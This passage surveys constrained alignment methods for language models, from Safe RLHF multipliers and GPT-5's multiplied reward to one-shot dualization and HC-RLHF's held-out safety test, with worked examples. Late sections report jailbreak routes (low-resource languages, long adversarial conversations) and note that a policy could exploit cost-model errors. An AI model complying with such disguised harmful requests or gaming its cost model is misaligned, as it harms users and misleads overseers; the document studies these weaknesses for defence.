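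Other researchers question whether reinforcement learning is necessary. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) reports that simple supervised losses, slightly modified to use both helpfulness and safety labels, can match and often exceed reinforcement learning methods. The paper's own method constrains individual training examples, which is closer to what Dai and colleagues first wanted.

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) drops the limit. Its method, LambdaMix, trains one model in which the relative weight of helpfulness and harmlessness can be changed after training. On a model with 9 billion parameters, changing the weight moved the average helpfulness score over a range of 1.9 points and the harmlessness score over 2.0, as measured by Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. Putting the desired weight in the prompt, the most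 responsive alternative, moved them by only 0.3 and 0.4. A developer can use LambdaMix to give different users different settings, but can't tell from the weight which setting keeps harm below a given level.

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of how a large developer combines the two signals. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the training used for GPT-5. Its stated aim is to maximize helpfulness within the limits of a safety policy, which sounds like constrained learning. The reward, however, is a product:

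$$\text{reward}=h\cdot s.$$

One model scores the helpfulness h of each response from 0 to 1, and another scores its safety s from 0 for a serious violation to 1 for full compliance. A thorough answer that goes slightly too far, with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5, gets a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A more general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6, so training favors it.

The product applies to each response separately, so a harmless answer to one user can't make up for a harmful answer to another. It also needs no multiplier. But it fixes the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness, since halving either score halves the product. It doesn't limit how often the model may give an unsafe answer, which depends on how strictly the safety model scores answers and how well training works.

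Yuan and colleagues also broadened the definition of helpfulness, so a refusal can earn a high h if it explains the problem and offers a safe alternative. In Safe RLHF's labels, the most helpful answer to the serial-killer prompt is also harmful. Under the broader definition, a good refusal can score well on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which removes some of the conflict between them before optimization begins.

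Yuan and colleagues compared the method with training that rewards the model for correctly complying or refusing. In a controlled experiment where the safety training was the only intended difference, human raters judged 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. The raters found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. An automated grader found that the new model gave slightly more unsafe responses to openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think these were mostly less severe. The comparison between GPT-5 and the older model o3 showed larger gains, but those models differ in many other ways.

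According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's February 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a preference for responses that both follow policy and are more helpful, which balances the two goals only implicitly. They cite Safe RLHF as another way to make the trade-off, but they didn't test a constrained objective against OpenAI's method of multiplying helpfulness and safety rewards, so it is unclear whether that method would do better than a limit with a Lagrange multiplier at the same rate of unsafe responses.

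## Solving for the multiplier in language model alignment

Safe RLHF adjusts its multiplier during training and keeps the last policy it produces. In the fairness experiments, the last model was often unreliable, and without convexity, the game between the model and the multiplier may have no equilibrium at a single model. The KL penalty in language model training, which the fairness methods lacked, eases both problems. It also allows researchers to calculate the multiplier before they train the policy.

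### One harmful prompt and two responses

Suppose that a model can answer a harmful prompt in only two ways, and that the reference model chooses between them with equal probability.

| Response | Reward | Cost | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Comply | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The limit on average cost is 0, and the KL weight β is 1. If the model complies with probability p, its average cost is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so p can be at most ½.

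For a given multiplier λ, the combined score r − λc is λ for refusing and 1 − λ for complying. The policy with the best trade-off between this score and the KL penalty complies with probability

$$p(\lambda) = \frac{e^{(1-\lambda)/\beta}}{e^{(1-\lambda)/\beta} + e^{\lambda/\beta}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1-2\lambda}{\beta}\right).$$

With no multiplier, the model complies 73% of the time, which exceeds the limit. At λ = 1, it complies 27% of the time, which is stricter than necessary. The optimal multiplier is 0.5, where the model complies exactly half the time.

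Without the KL penalty, the best response is whichever answer has the higher score, so the model always complies if λ is below 0.5 and always refuses if λ is above it. At exactly 0.5, every value of p scores the same, so training could return the correct policy or one that always complies. This abrupt switch forced fairness researchers to mix classifiers. The KL penalty makes compliance change gradually with λ, but the change is still sharp if the penalty is small. When λ rises from 0.45 to 0.55, compliance falls from 52% to 48% if β is 1, and from 88% to 12% if β is 0.05.

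Even without the penalty, a developer would not have to store several models, because a language model already chooses its responses at random. Earlier work on constrained reinforcement learning did return mixtures. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) combines a no-regret learner, which sets the weights on the constraints, with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and mixes the policies from all rounds. The distance from the constraint set shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, apart from an error that remains if the reinforcement learning algorithm is imperfect. To run a mixture, the program draws one policy and follows it for a whole episode. As *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) notes, a single policy can reproduce the result through marginalization. For language models with mixture weights αᵢ, the single model's probability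 for the next token w would be

$$\pi(w \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\, \pi_i(\text{text so far})\, \pi_i(w \mid \text{text so far})}{\sum_i \alpha_i\, \pi_i(\text{text so far})}.$$

The combined model weights each model's next-token probabilities in proportion to how likely that model was to have written the text so far. Suppose one model always begins with "Sure" and complies, while the other always begins with "Sorry" and refuses. The combined model uses each opening half the time, but after "Sure" only the first model has any weight, so the response stays coherent. A plain average of the two models' next-token probabilities could produce an answer that begins by agreeing and ends by refusing.

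The optimal policy in this example satisfies the constraint on average but still gives the harmful answer to half the people who ask. Someone who asks five times has a 97% chance of getting it at least once. Lowering the limit to −0.8 would raise the multiplier to about 1.6 and reduce compliance to 10%, but no finite multiplier would reduce it to zero.

### Calculating the multiplier before training

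The formula for p(λ) has a counterpart for any number of prompts and responses:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{[r(x,y)\,-\,\lambda c(x,y)]/\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use it to eliminate the policy from the search for the multiplier. Substituting the formula into the Lagrangian gives the dual function, the best value the model player can reach at each multiplier:

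$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\ln\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - \tau)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

For the two-response example, D(λ) is ln(½e^(1−λ) + ½e^λ). It equals 0.62 at λ = 0, falls to 0.5 at λ = 0.5 and returns to 0.62 at λ = 1. This minimum is also the best value of the constrained problem, where the expected reward is ½ and the KL penalty is zero. The two values agree because, as with Safe RLHF, there is no duality gap over the set of all possible policies.

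The dual function has only one variable for each constraint and is convex, so any local minimum the search finds is also a global minimum. Its slope at λ is the limit minus the average cost of π_λ. If the average cost exceeds the limit, the slope is negative and the search increases λ.

None of this requires training, because the inner average is taken over responses from the reference model. A program can generate those responses once, score them, and then test any multiplier by reweighting them. Suppose it samples 128 responses to the harmful prompt and 64 of them comply. At λ = 0, each compliant response has weight e, or 2.72, and each refusal has weight 1, so the weighted average cost is 0.46 and λ must rise. At λ = 0.5, all the weights are equal and the average cost is 0.

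The fairness reduction needed a full training run to find the best response to each new set of multipliers. Huang and colleagues train the policy only once, after the search, with r − λ\*c as an ordinary reward. They call this "one-shot" alignment.

For the training run, they use direct preference optimization (DPO), a supervised method that replaces the reinforcement learning step. They take pairs of responses and choose a winner at random, with the Bradley-Terry probability that follows from the combined scores. The network then minimizes

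$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where y₊ is the winner and y₋ the loser. At λ = 0.5, refusing and complying have the same score, so each wins half the time and the loss is lowest when the two stay equally likely. At λ = 0, complying wins 73% of the time, and the loss is lowest when the model complies 73% of the time.

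### A margin over the reference model

Huang and colleagues require the new policy's average safety score, which is the cost with its sign reversed, to exceed the reference model's by a margin b. If every cost is 2 points too high, both averages fall equally and the constraint doesn't change. This avoids the zero-point problem in Safe RLHF, where the same error would make the policy stricter than intended. The disadvantage is that the margin doesn't correspond to an absolute level of harm, so a very harmful model may still be harmful after a 3-point improvement.

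The margin also removes the need for separate reward and cost models. In a second version of the method, Huang and colleagues use DPO to train one language model on helpfulness comparisons and another on safety comparisons. A response's score under each model is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under that model to its probability under the reference model. These scores are correct only up to a constant that depends on the prompt, and the constant cancels in the margin. This version takes three fine-tuning runs instead of one, and it did slightly worse in their tests because the scores from the two intermediate models were imperfect measures of helpfulness and safety.

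They tested the main version on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, using Safe RLHF's released reward and cost models. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, solved for the multiplier at eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, and trained a model for each margin. The reweighted samples predicted the trained models' safety improvement well, and the models nearly met their constraints. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method had the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety of those compared. However, the comparison used the first version of the Safe RLHF model, which predates the later rounds of red-teaming.

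The accurate predictions show that the optimization worked, but they provide little evidence about harm, because the same cost model set the constraint and measured the result. Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the cost model cause only small violations, but they measure those errors on the reference model's responses, and training moves the policy away from that model. Suppose the cost model wrongly scores a kind of harmful response as safe, and that kind makes up 1% of the reference model's output. The trained policy may produce it far more often.

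The search also depends on having enough samples. The estimated multiplier stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it tended to be too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for large margins. This is probably because strict limits put most of the weight on responses that the reference model rarely produces. If only 2% of its responses to a prompt are safe, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 128 has an 8% chance. The search then has to raise the multiplier further to get the required improvement from the other prompts.

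Two other methods from 2024 use the same exponential formula. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) trains for reward and safety one after the other, in either order. Because exp((r − λc)/β) is the product of a reward factor and a cost factor, this ideally gives the same result as training on both at once. The method still needs the right λ, and Huang and colleagues object that it sets λ conservatively, so it may not solve the original problem.

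Constrained DPO alternates between a DPO run at the current multiplier and an update of the multiplier. According to Huang and colleagues, this takes much more computation than reweighting stored samples, and the update also allows the multiplier to become negative. Suppose the limit in the two-response example is 0.8. The unconstrained policy has an average cost of only 0.46, so the multiplier should be zero. Without a floor at zero, the updates would keep lowering the multiplier to about −0.6. The resulting policy would be more harmful than the unconstrained one, complying 90% of the time and raising the average cost to exactly 0.8.

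### When the network cannot represent the ideal policy

The formula for π_λ assumes that the policy can be any distribution. A network with limited parameters may have to treat different prompts alike, in which case the multiplier from the formula can be wrong.

We can add an equally common harmless prompt to the example, for which complying has reward 1, refusing has reward 0, and both have cost −1. We set the limit on the average cost over both prompts to −0.5. A policy that can treat the two prompts differently would comply with the harmful request half the time and with the harmless one 73% of the time, with a multiplier of 0.5. But if the network can't tell the prompts apart, it has to comply with both at the same rate.

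| Policy | Multiplier | Complies with harmful prompt | Complies with harmless prompt | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.5 | 50% | 73% | −0.50 |
| Limited network | 0.5 | 62% | 62% | −0.38 |
| Limited network | 1.0 | 50% | 50% | −0.50 |

At the calculated multiplier, the limited network violates the limit. Meeting the limit requires twice that multiplier and lowers the network's compliance with the harmless prompt too. The best achievable objective, reward minus the KL penalty, falls from 0.56 to 0.50. This loss of 0.06 is an example of a parametrization gap, the reduction in the objective caused by optimizing over a network's parameters instead of over all distributions.

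A network of limited size can also bring back the duality gap, because it may be unable to produce the average of two output distributions that it can produce separately. The set of available policies is then not convex, and the best response can jump from one policy to another, skipping those between, as the multiplier changes. This happened in the cosine problem. The fairness reduction avoided it by allowing mixtures of the available classifiers.

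The damage this can do depends on how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. Suppose that for every policy, some setting of the network gives response probabilities within ν of that policy's in total variation. If costs lie between −1 and 1, replacing the ideal policy with its nearest network changes the average cost by at most 2ν. With ν = 0.05, the network might miss the limit by up to 0.1, and to compensate, a developer could tighten the limit by that amount. Theorists have since shown that dual methods can find an optimal constrained language model up to a parametrization gap of this kind, with bounds on both the objective and the constraints.

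A developer can correct the multiplier by measuring the trained network's own average cost, adjusting λ and training again. In the example, the measured cost after the first run would be −0.38, and later adjustments would move λ toward 1. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* calls such methods "multi-shot" and points out that each run still solves a non-convex problem only approximately. Repeated training also gives up the main saving of the one-shot method.

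The gap may be small for a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary prompts, since Huang and colleagues' predictions matched their trained models well. It is probably larger where the model has trouble recognizing harm, such as when someone disguises a harmful request as a harmless one.

### Making the last policy converge

One-shot alignment avoids the game between the two players. Developers who instead adjust the multiplier during training need some assurance about the final policy, but ordinary updates guarantee only that the average over all steps approaches a solution.

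The usual illustration is a game in which one player picks x to raise xy and the other picks y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size α at the same time, their distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + α²) each step, so they circle outward. Constrained RLHF can circle in the same way because the Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier, and this causes the overshooting that Stooke and colleagues described.

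The KL penalty damps this motion by pulling the policy toward the reference model. In the two-response example, a linear approximation near the solution shows that, with moderate step sizes for the policy, simultaneous updates spiral toward the solution if the multiplier's step size is smaller than β and away from it if the step size is larger. A developer who weakens the KL penalty to get more reward therefore has to reduce the multiplier's step size.

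The optimistic primal-dual method in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* adds a prediction to each step. The program keeps an actual version and a predicted version of both the policy and the multiplier. It first predicts where each is heading, using the other's previous prediction. It then goes back to the actual versions and updates each of them against the other's new prediction. With one constraint, the actual policy π̂ₜ and multiplier λ̂ₜ satisfy

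$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*} \,\|\, \hat{\pi}_t)\big] + (\lambda^{*} - \hat{\lambda}_t)^2 \;\le\; C\rho^{\,t-1}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1.$$

The distance to the solution thus has a bound that shrinks by a fixed percentage at every step, and it applies to the last policy itself. The proof makes three assumptions:

- Some policy meets every constraint with room to spare.
- All reward and cost scores have a fixed maximum size.
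- The reference model gives every possible response a probability of at least some p_min above zero.

The third assumption is true of any model that samples from its full vocabulary, but p_min is extremely small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰.

This matters for the second theorem, which covers networks. It guarantees only that the last policy ends up near the solution, at a distance that depends on p_min and on the error in each policy update. It also requires that the network can meet the constraints with some margin and that its log-probabilities change smoothly with its parameters. The errors accumulate to as much as 2/(1 − ρ) times the error term for a single step, or 200 times if ρ is 0.99. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that prediction stabilizes training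 than as a source of usable numbers.

The paper illustrates the method with a problem much like the two-response example. One response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, the first may be chosen at most 30% of the time, β is 0.05, and the policy and multiplier both use a step size of 0.6. Ordinary updates never converge, while the optimistic method does. But by the same linear approximation, simultaneous ordinary updates would converge if the multiplier's step size were below about 0.24. They would also converge at the original step size if the multiplier were updated after each policy update, using the new policy, instead of at the same time. The example shows that ordinary updates can fail in a problem with a KL penalty, but a developer may be able to fix them by simpler means than the optimistic method.

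The larger experiment used Alpaca-7B and Safe RLHF's released reward and cost models. The policy had ordinary PPO-style updates, and the prediction entered through the multiplier, whose logarithm moved in the direction

$$2g_t - g_{t-1},$$

where g_t is the gradient at step t. If the violation falls from 3 to 2, the program acts as if it were already 1. Summed over a run, this rule adds the current violation to the total of past violations. That is one of the two corrections that Stooke and colleagues had proposed for simulated robots in 2020, so the practical algorithm is less new than the theorem.

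The optimistic version met the safety constraint with a competitive reward, while the ordinary version ended up less safe. On evaluation, the optimistic version scored better on both reward and safety. But the experiment deliberately used large step sizes to make ordinary updates unstable. The multiplier's step size was 0.5, 50 times the value in the first round of Safe RLHF. The results therefore show that the optimistic method tolerates poor settings, which is useful when each run is expensive, but not that it beats well-tuned ordinary updates. The scores also came from the same reward and cost models that guided training.

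### Guarantees for an average of policies

Other recent theory still covers only the average. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) removes the reward and cost models, treats a conversation as a process that can continue indefinitely, and gives later turns less weight. In each round, evaluators compare pairs of conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness, and judge whether single conversations are acceptable.

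The algorithm converts votes directly into scores. If 48 of 64 evaluators prefer one conversation, the Bradley-Terry model implies a lead of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1 points. With T rounds, M evaluators per question and conversations cut off after H turns, the average shortfall in reward and the violation of the constraint are both at most proportional to the sum of three errors. The optimization error is 1/√T. The error from having only M evaluators is L√(ln M / M), where L measures how strongly mistakes in the votes affect the scores. The error from cutting conversations short is γ^H/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount per turn. Running more rounds reduces only the optimization error, so it can't make up for having too few evaluators.

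The constraint holds for the average over all rounds, so some policies can be too harmful if others are safer than necessary. To get the guarantee, a developer would have to draw one of the T policies at random for each conversation, as with the mixtures used in fair classification.

The method is also far from practical for language models. It stores a separate number for every combination of situation and action, and the faster of its two algorithms requires evaluators to judge every combination in every round. Liu and colleagues tested it on a simulated problem with 10 situations, 4 actions and artificial evaluators. With 64 evaluators, that would take at least 5,120 comparisons per round (40 combinations, two questions each). In a real conversation, every possible history is a different situation. The second algorithm avoids having to judge every combination by comparing the current policy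 with a slightly altered copy. But part of its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving that part takes 16 times as many rounds instead of 4. In the simulation it converged much more slowly.

### Applying the multiplier when the model responds

If the reference model's responses are enough to find the multiplier, a developer might skip fine-tuning and use the multiplier only to choose among responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* does this with the same dual function. It finds the multiplier once, by binary search on a small calibration set of prompts. For each new prompt, the frozen model generates N responses, and the program returns the one with the highest r − λc. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) also applies duality at inference time, but describes an iterative search for the multiplier as too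 computationally demanding at that stage. Calibrating in advance avoids that search, though the multiplier may be wrong if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes the calibrated multiplier as the solution of the constrained problem for this best-of-N method. Strictly, that is true only of the policy π_λ, which samples responses in proportion to their weights. Best-of-N always takes the highest-scoring response, which brings back the jump. In the two-response example with N = 4, the calibrated λ is exactly 0.5. Just below that value, the program complies whenever at least one of the four responses does, which happens 94% of the time. Just above it, the program complies only if all four do, which happens 6% of the time.

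Real prompts have many possible responses with different scores, which smooths the average. In tests with two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama and Qwen, multipliers smaller than the calibrated one violated the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

These tests are more reassuring than the paper's error bound, which grows exponentially as β shrinks. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, β = 1, a search over multipliers from 0 to 1, and 128 responses per prompt, the bound allows an error of about 137 in an average cost that can't exceed 1. Reducing that part of the bound to 0.1 would take about 240 million responses per prompt.

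The best-of-N method chooses among responses from a frozen model. It was competitive with SafeDPO, which requires fine-tuning, but Safe RLHF had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness on 1,024 test prompts. Best-of-N can't produce a good answer that the frozen model never writes, and it takes N times as much compute per reply.

When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, however, changing the multiplier made almost no difference to their helpfulness or harmlessness ratings. The paper attributes this to the judge, whose two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. A judge that treats helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly the same would miss a trade-off between them. But the multiplier may instead mainly change features of the responses, such as alarming words, that affect the cost models' scores but not other judges' ratings.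 Human ratings of the same responses could distinguish between these explanations.

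## Testing a harmlessness constraint on held-out prompts

A finished model can exceed its cost limit whether developers calculate the multiplier in advance or adjust it during training, and Safe RLHF has no rule for what happens then. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds one in a method called High-Confidence Safe RLHF, or HC-RLHF. Developers train a model much as in Safe RLHF, then measure its average cost on prompts kept out of training. They reject the model unless that average is so far below the limit that luck is unlikely to explain it.

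### From fair predictions to language models

HC-RLHF applies the Seldonian framework, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. They had first set it out in a preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017). Most constrained methods look for a model that meets a limit on the data at hand. The Seldonian framework instead sets a condition for the whole training procedure:

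$$\Pr\big(g(\mathrm{alg}(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here D is the data, alg(D) is what the procedure returns, g is the true violation of the limit on new cases, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The procedure may also return "No Solution Found", which counts as safe because the developer can keep the old model.

Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to test the framework on fairness. The classifiers predicted whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, under five fairness definitions and with δ set to 5%. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five definitions, while Fairlearn's version of the exponentiated-gradient reduction violated at least one. The comparison somewhat favors the Seldonian algorithms, because they were allowed to return no classifier when they had too little data, and Fairlearn always returned one.

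Another of their experiments is closer to RLHF. An algorithm adjusted insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes. A standard method often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian version never did so in 200 trials.

### Training under a pessimistic limit

HC-RLHF first splits the prompts into a training set and a safety set. It then trains the policy with a Lagrange multiplier, as Safe RLHF does, but under a stricter constraint:

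$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[c] + K\hat{s} \le \tau, \qquad K = 4\,\frac{t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_n}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here ŝ is the standard deviation of the costs, B is the batch size, n is the number of safety prompts, and each t is a quantile of Student's t distribution, about 1.28 when δ is 10%. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. The extra margin is there because training checks the policy against the same prompts many times, so the policy tends to look safer on them than it is.

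With a batch of 128 responses and 4,000 safety prompts, K is about 0.5, so if the standard deviation is 2, the policy must reach an average cost about 1 point below the limit. The final test requires a margin of only 0.04, and nearly all of the difference comes from the small batch.

The standard deviation also changes the reward for each response. Apart from a constant, the program subtracts

$$\lambda\left[c + \frac{K\,(c-\bar c)^2}{2\hat{s}}\right]$$

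from the helpfulness reward, where c̄ is the average cost. The squared term penalizes unusually safe responses as well as unusually harmful ones. When K is 0.5, lowering a response's cost stops helping once it is two standard deviations below average.

### The safety test

After training, the policy answers the safety prompts and the cost model scores the responses. The program computes an upper confidence bound on the true average cost:

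$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

It returns the model if U is at or below the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the measured average is −0.10, the standard deviation is 2.0, the limit is 0 and δ is 5%.

| Safety prompts | Margin for chance | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.104 | +0.004 | No solution found |
| 1,200 | 0.095 | −0.005 | Model returned |

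The same measured average fails with 1,000 prompts and passes with 1,200, because chance affects the average of a larger sample less. In practice a developer would want more than 1,200. If the true average is −0.10, the average measured on 1,200 prompts will be higher than that about half the time, and the model will then probably fail. The developer needs about 2,500 prompts for an 80% chance of passing.

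The procedure fails only if the true average is above the limit while U is at or below it. U must then be lower than the true average, which happens with probability at most δ. Network size and training details don't matter, because the safety prompts had no influence on the model. Using separate prompts avoids the overfitting that made fairness constraints unreliable in deep networks.

The 5% refers to how often the procedure lets an unsafe model through. The share of unsafe models among those that pass also depends on how good the training is, so a model that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, each with a true average just above the limit, and tests each on its own prompts. About five will pass, and all five will be too harmful.

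The t-test assumes that the average cost follows a normal distribution, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that depend on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". Chittepu and colleagues also give a version of the test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only a known range for the costs but is much harder to pass. If costs can range from −10 to 10, a model with a measured average of −0.10 needs about 60,000 prompts to pass, compared with about 1,100 for the t-test.

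### Results on three small models

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using reward and cost models trained on the comparisons that Ji and colleagues released. They set δ to 10%.

To measure the failure rate, they ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with data sets of 1,000 prompts and a limit of 0. None of the resulting models exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But all 30 candidates passed the safety test. The pessimistic training alone was enough to keep them within the limit, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably the test rejects unsafe models.

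Experiments with Llama-3.2-3B tested five limits, once each, using 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the test. HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. This is to be expected, since HC-RLHF aims below the limit, and Safe RLHF might have done as well with a stricter setting.

GPT-4o-mini then compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts.

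| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

Against the models from before RLHF, HC-RLHF won between 81 and 87 of the 100 comparisons, and Safe RLHF won between 61 and 77.

HC-RLHF's lead over Safe RLHF on helpfulness is probably too large to be chance, while its lead on harmlessness is borderline. The safety test can't have caused either lead, since it only accepts or rejects a finished model. The stricter constraint is also unlikely to explain the gain in helpfulness. Every policy that satisfies it also satisfies Safe RLHF's constraint, so the best objective Safe RLHF could reach is at least as high. The optimizer is a more likely cause, since HC-RLHF used a variant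 of REINFORCE that compares two responses to each prompt, whereas Safe RLHF was designed around PPO.

Even when it works perfectly, HC-RLHF guarantees only that the average cost-model score is within the limit on new prompts from the same source as the safety set. The guarantee may no longer hold if developers reuse the test or users ask questions unlike those in the safety set. If the cost model is wrong, an average score within the limit is also weak evidence of harmlessness.

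### Testing again after a failure

A developer whose model fails the test will usually change something and try again. If each model is exactly at the limit and has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 23% for five models and 64% for 20. Results on the same prompts are partly correlated, so the real figures would be somewhat lower.

The standard correction divides δ by the number of planned tests. With 20 tests, each gets a δ of 0.25%, and the model in the worked example needs about 3,150 prompts instead of 1,100. The correction remains valid on a single safety set if the developer learns only that each model failed and stops at the first pass. It fails if the developer reads the harmful responses and trains on similar prompts, because the safety set then becomes training data, as the held-out images did in the experiments of Cherepanova and colleagues.

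Using a new safety set for each test avoids that problem. A new safety set takes less work to collect than new data for a fairness test, because the prompts need no human labels. A company with many users can also draw the prompts from real traffic. Yuan and colleagues evaluated OpenAI's models on safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT conversations, though they did not run a test of this kind.

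### Prompts unlike those in the safety set

Chittepu and colleagues assume that the mix of prompts stays the same after release, and they acknowledge that it may not. A small change in the mix can turn the average cost from negative to positive, even if the model stays the same. Suppose 90% of the safety prompts are ordinary, with an average cost of −0.5, and 10% are hostile, with an average cost of 3.5. The overall average is −0.10. If the hostile share rises to 15%, the average becomes +0.10.

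Recent measurements suggest that the average cost can also change a great deal when people make the same requests in a different way, and the evidence is strongest for changes of language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with harmful prompts in five languages.

| Language | Compliance with harmful prompts |
|---|---|
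| English | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 92.0% |

This model would comply with 4.9% of harmful prompts if all of them were in English, and with 9.3% if one in 20 were in Tajik.

Other studies find the same pattern. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that after safety training in widely used languages alone, 5.9% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded in one multilingual test and 23.4% in another. *LSR* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF reduced harmful output by about 45% in languages with plentiful training data but by only 20% in those without. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), also concludes that safety behavior often weakens in such languages.

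When a model fails to refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages, it still seems to detect the harm. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that researchers could still tell harmful from harmless requests in these languages from the model's internal activations. Strengthening the activation pattern associated with harm in well-resourced languages made the model refuse again.

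HC-RLHF tests single responses, so it also leaves long conversations untested. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models on two requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for a harmful answer. A separate classifier judged 85% to 100% of the first replies safe. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the 51st it was 15% to 44%.

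The simulated user's messages generally became milder as the conversations went on, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions remain in the conversation and make further ones more likely. The study used only two requests and one classifier, which is too little to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, but the decline appeared in every model. *SafeMT* (2025) likewise found more harmful responses in longer dialogues with models that accept images.

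There is less evidence about new kinds of prompts in the same language. *PsychoSafe* (2026) fine-tuned a model until it almost never complied with the harmful requests in one benchmark, excluding prompts that overlapped with the training data. From results on another benchmark, XSTest, the paper concludes that the benefits of fine-tuning "stay in-domain". A system prompt generalized better, raising the base model's refusals of harmful XSTest requests from 59% to 78.5%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 13% to 24%.

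None of these studies tested a model trained with HC-RLHF, and most of the models had gone through their developers' own safety training. The studies still show that a good average on one kind of prompt is weak evidence about another. The Seldonian framework allows several constraints at once, so a developer could run a separate test for each language or conversation length. With ten languages and a total δ of 5%, the model in the worked example would need about 2,650 prompts in each language. Fairness researchers have the same difficulty with small groups. Separate tests also miss any kind of prompt that nobody thought to list.

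### Errors in the cost model

The safety test assumes the cost model's scores are correct. Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model to train the policy, test it and count failures afterwards, so a policy that had learned to exploit the cost model's errors would have passed at every stage.

They also trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without the part of Safe RLHF's loss that uses safety labels, so the model's zero point is arbitrary and a limit of 0 has no fixed meaning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a later paper by the same group, used a limit of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen. The paper attributes this difference to the two base models' different starting costs, though different zero points could have the same effect.

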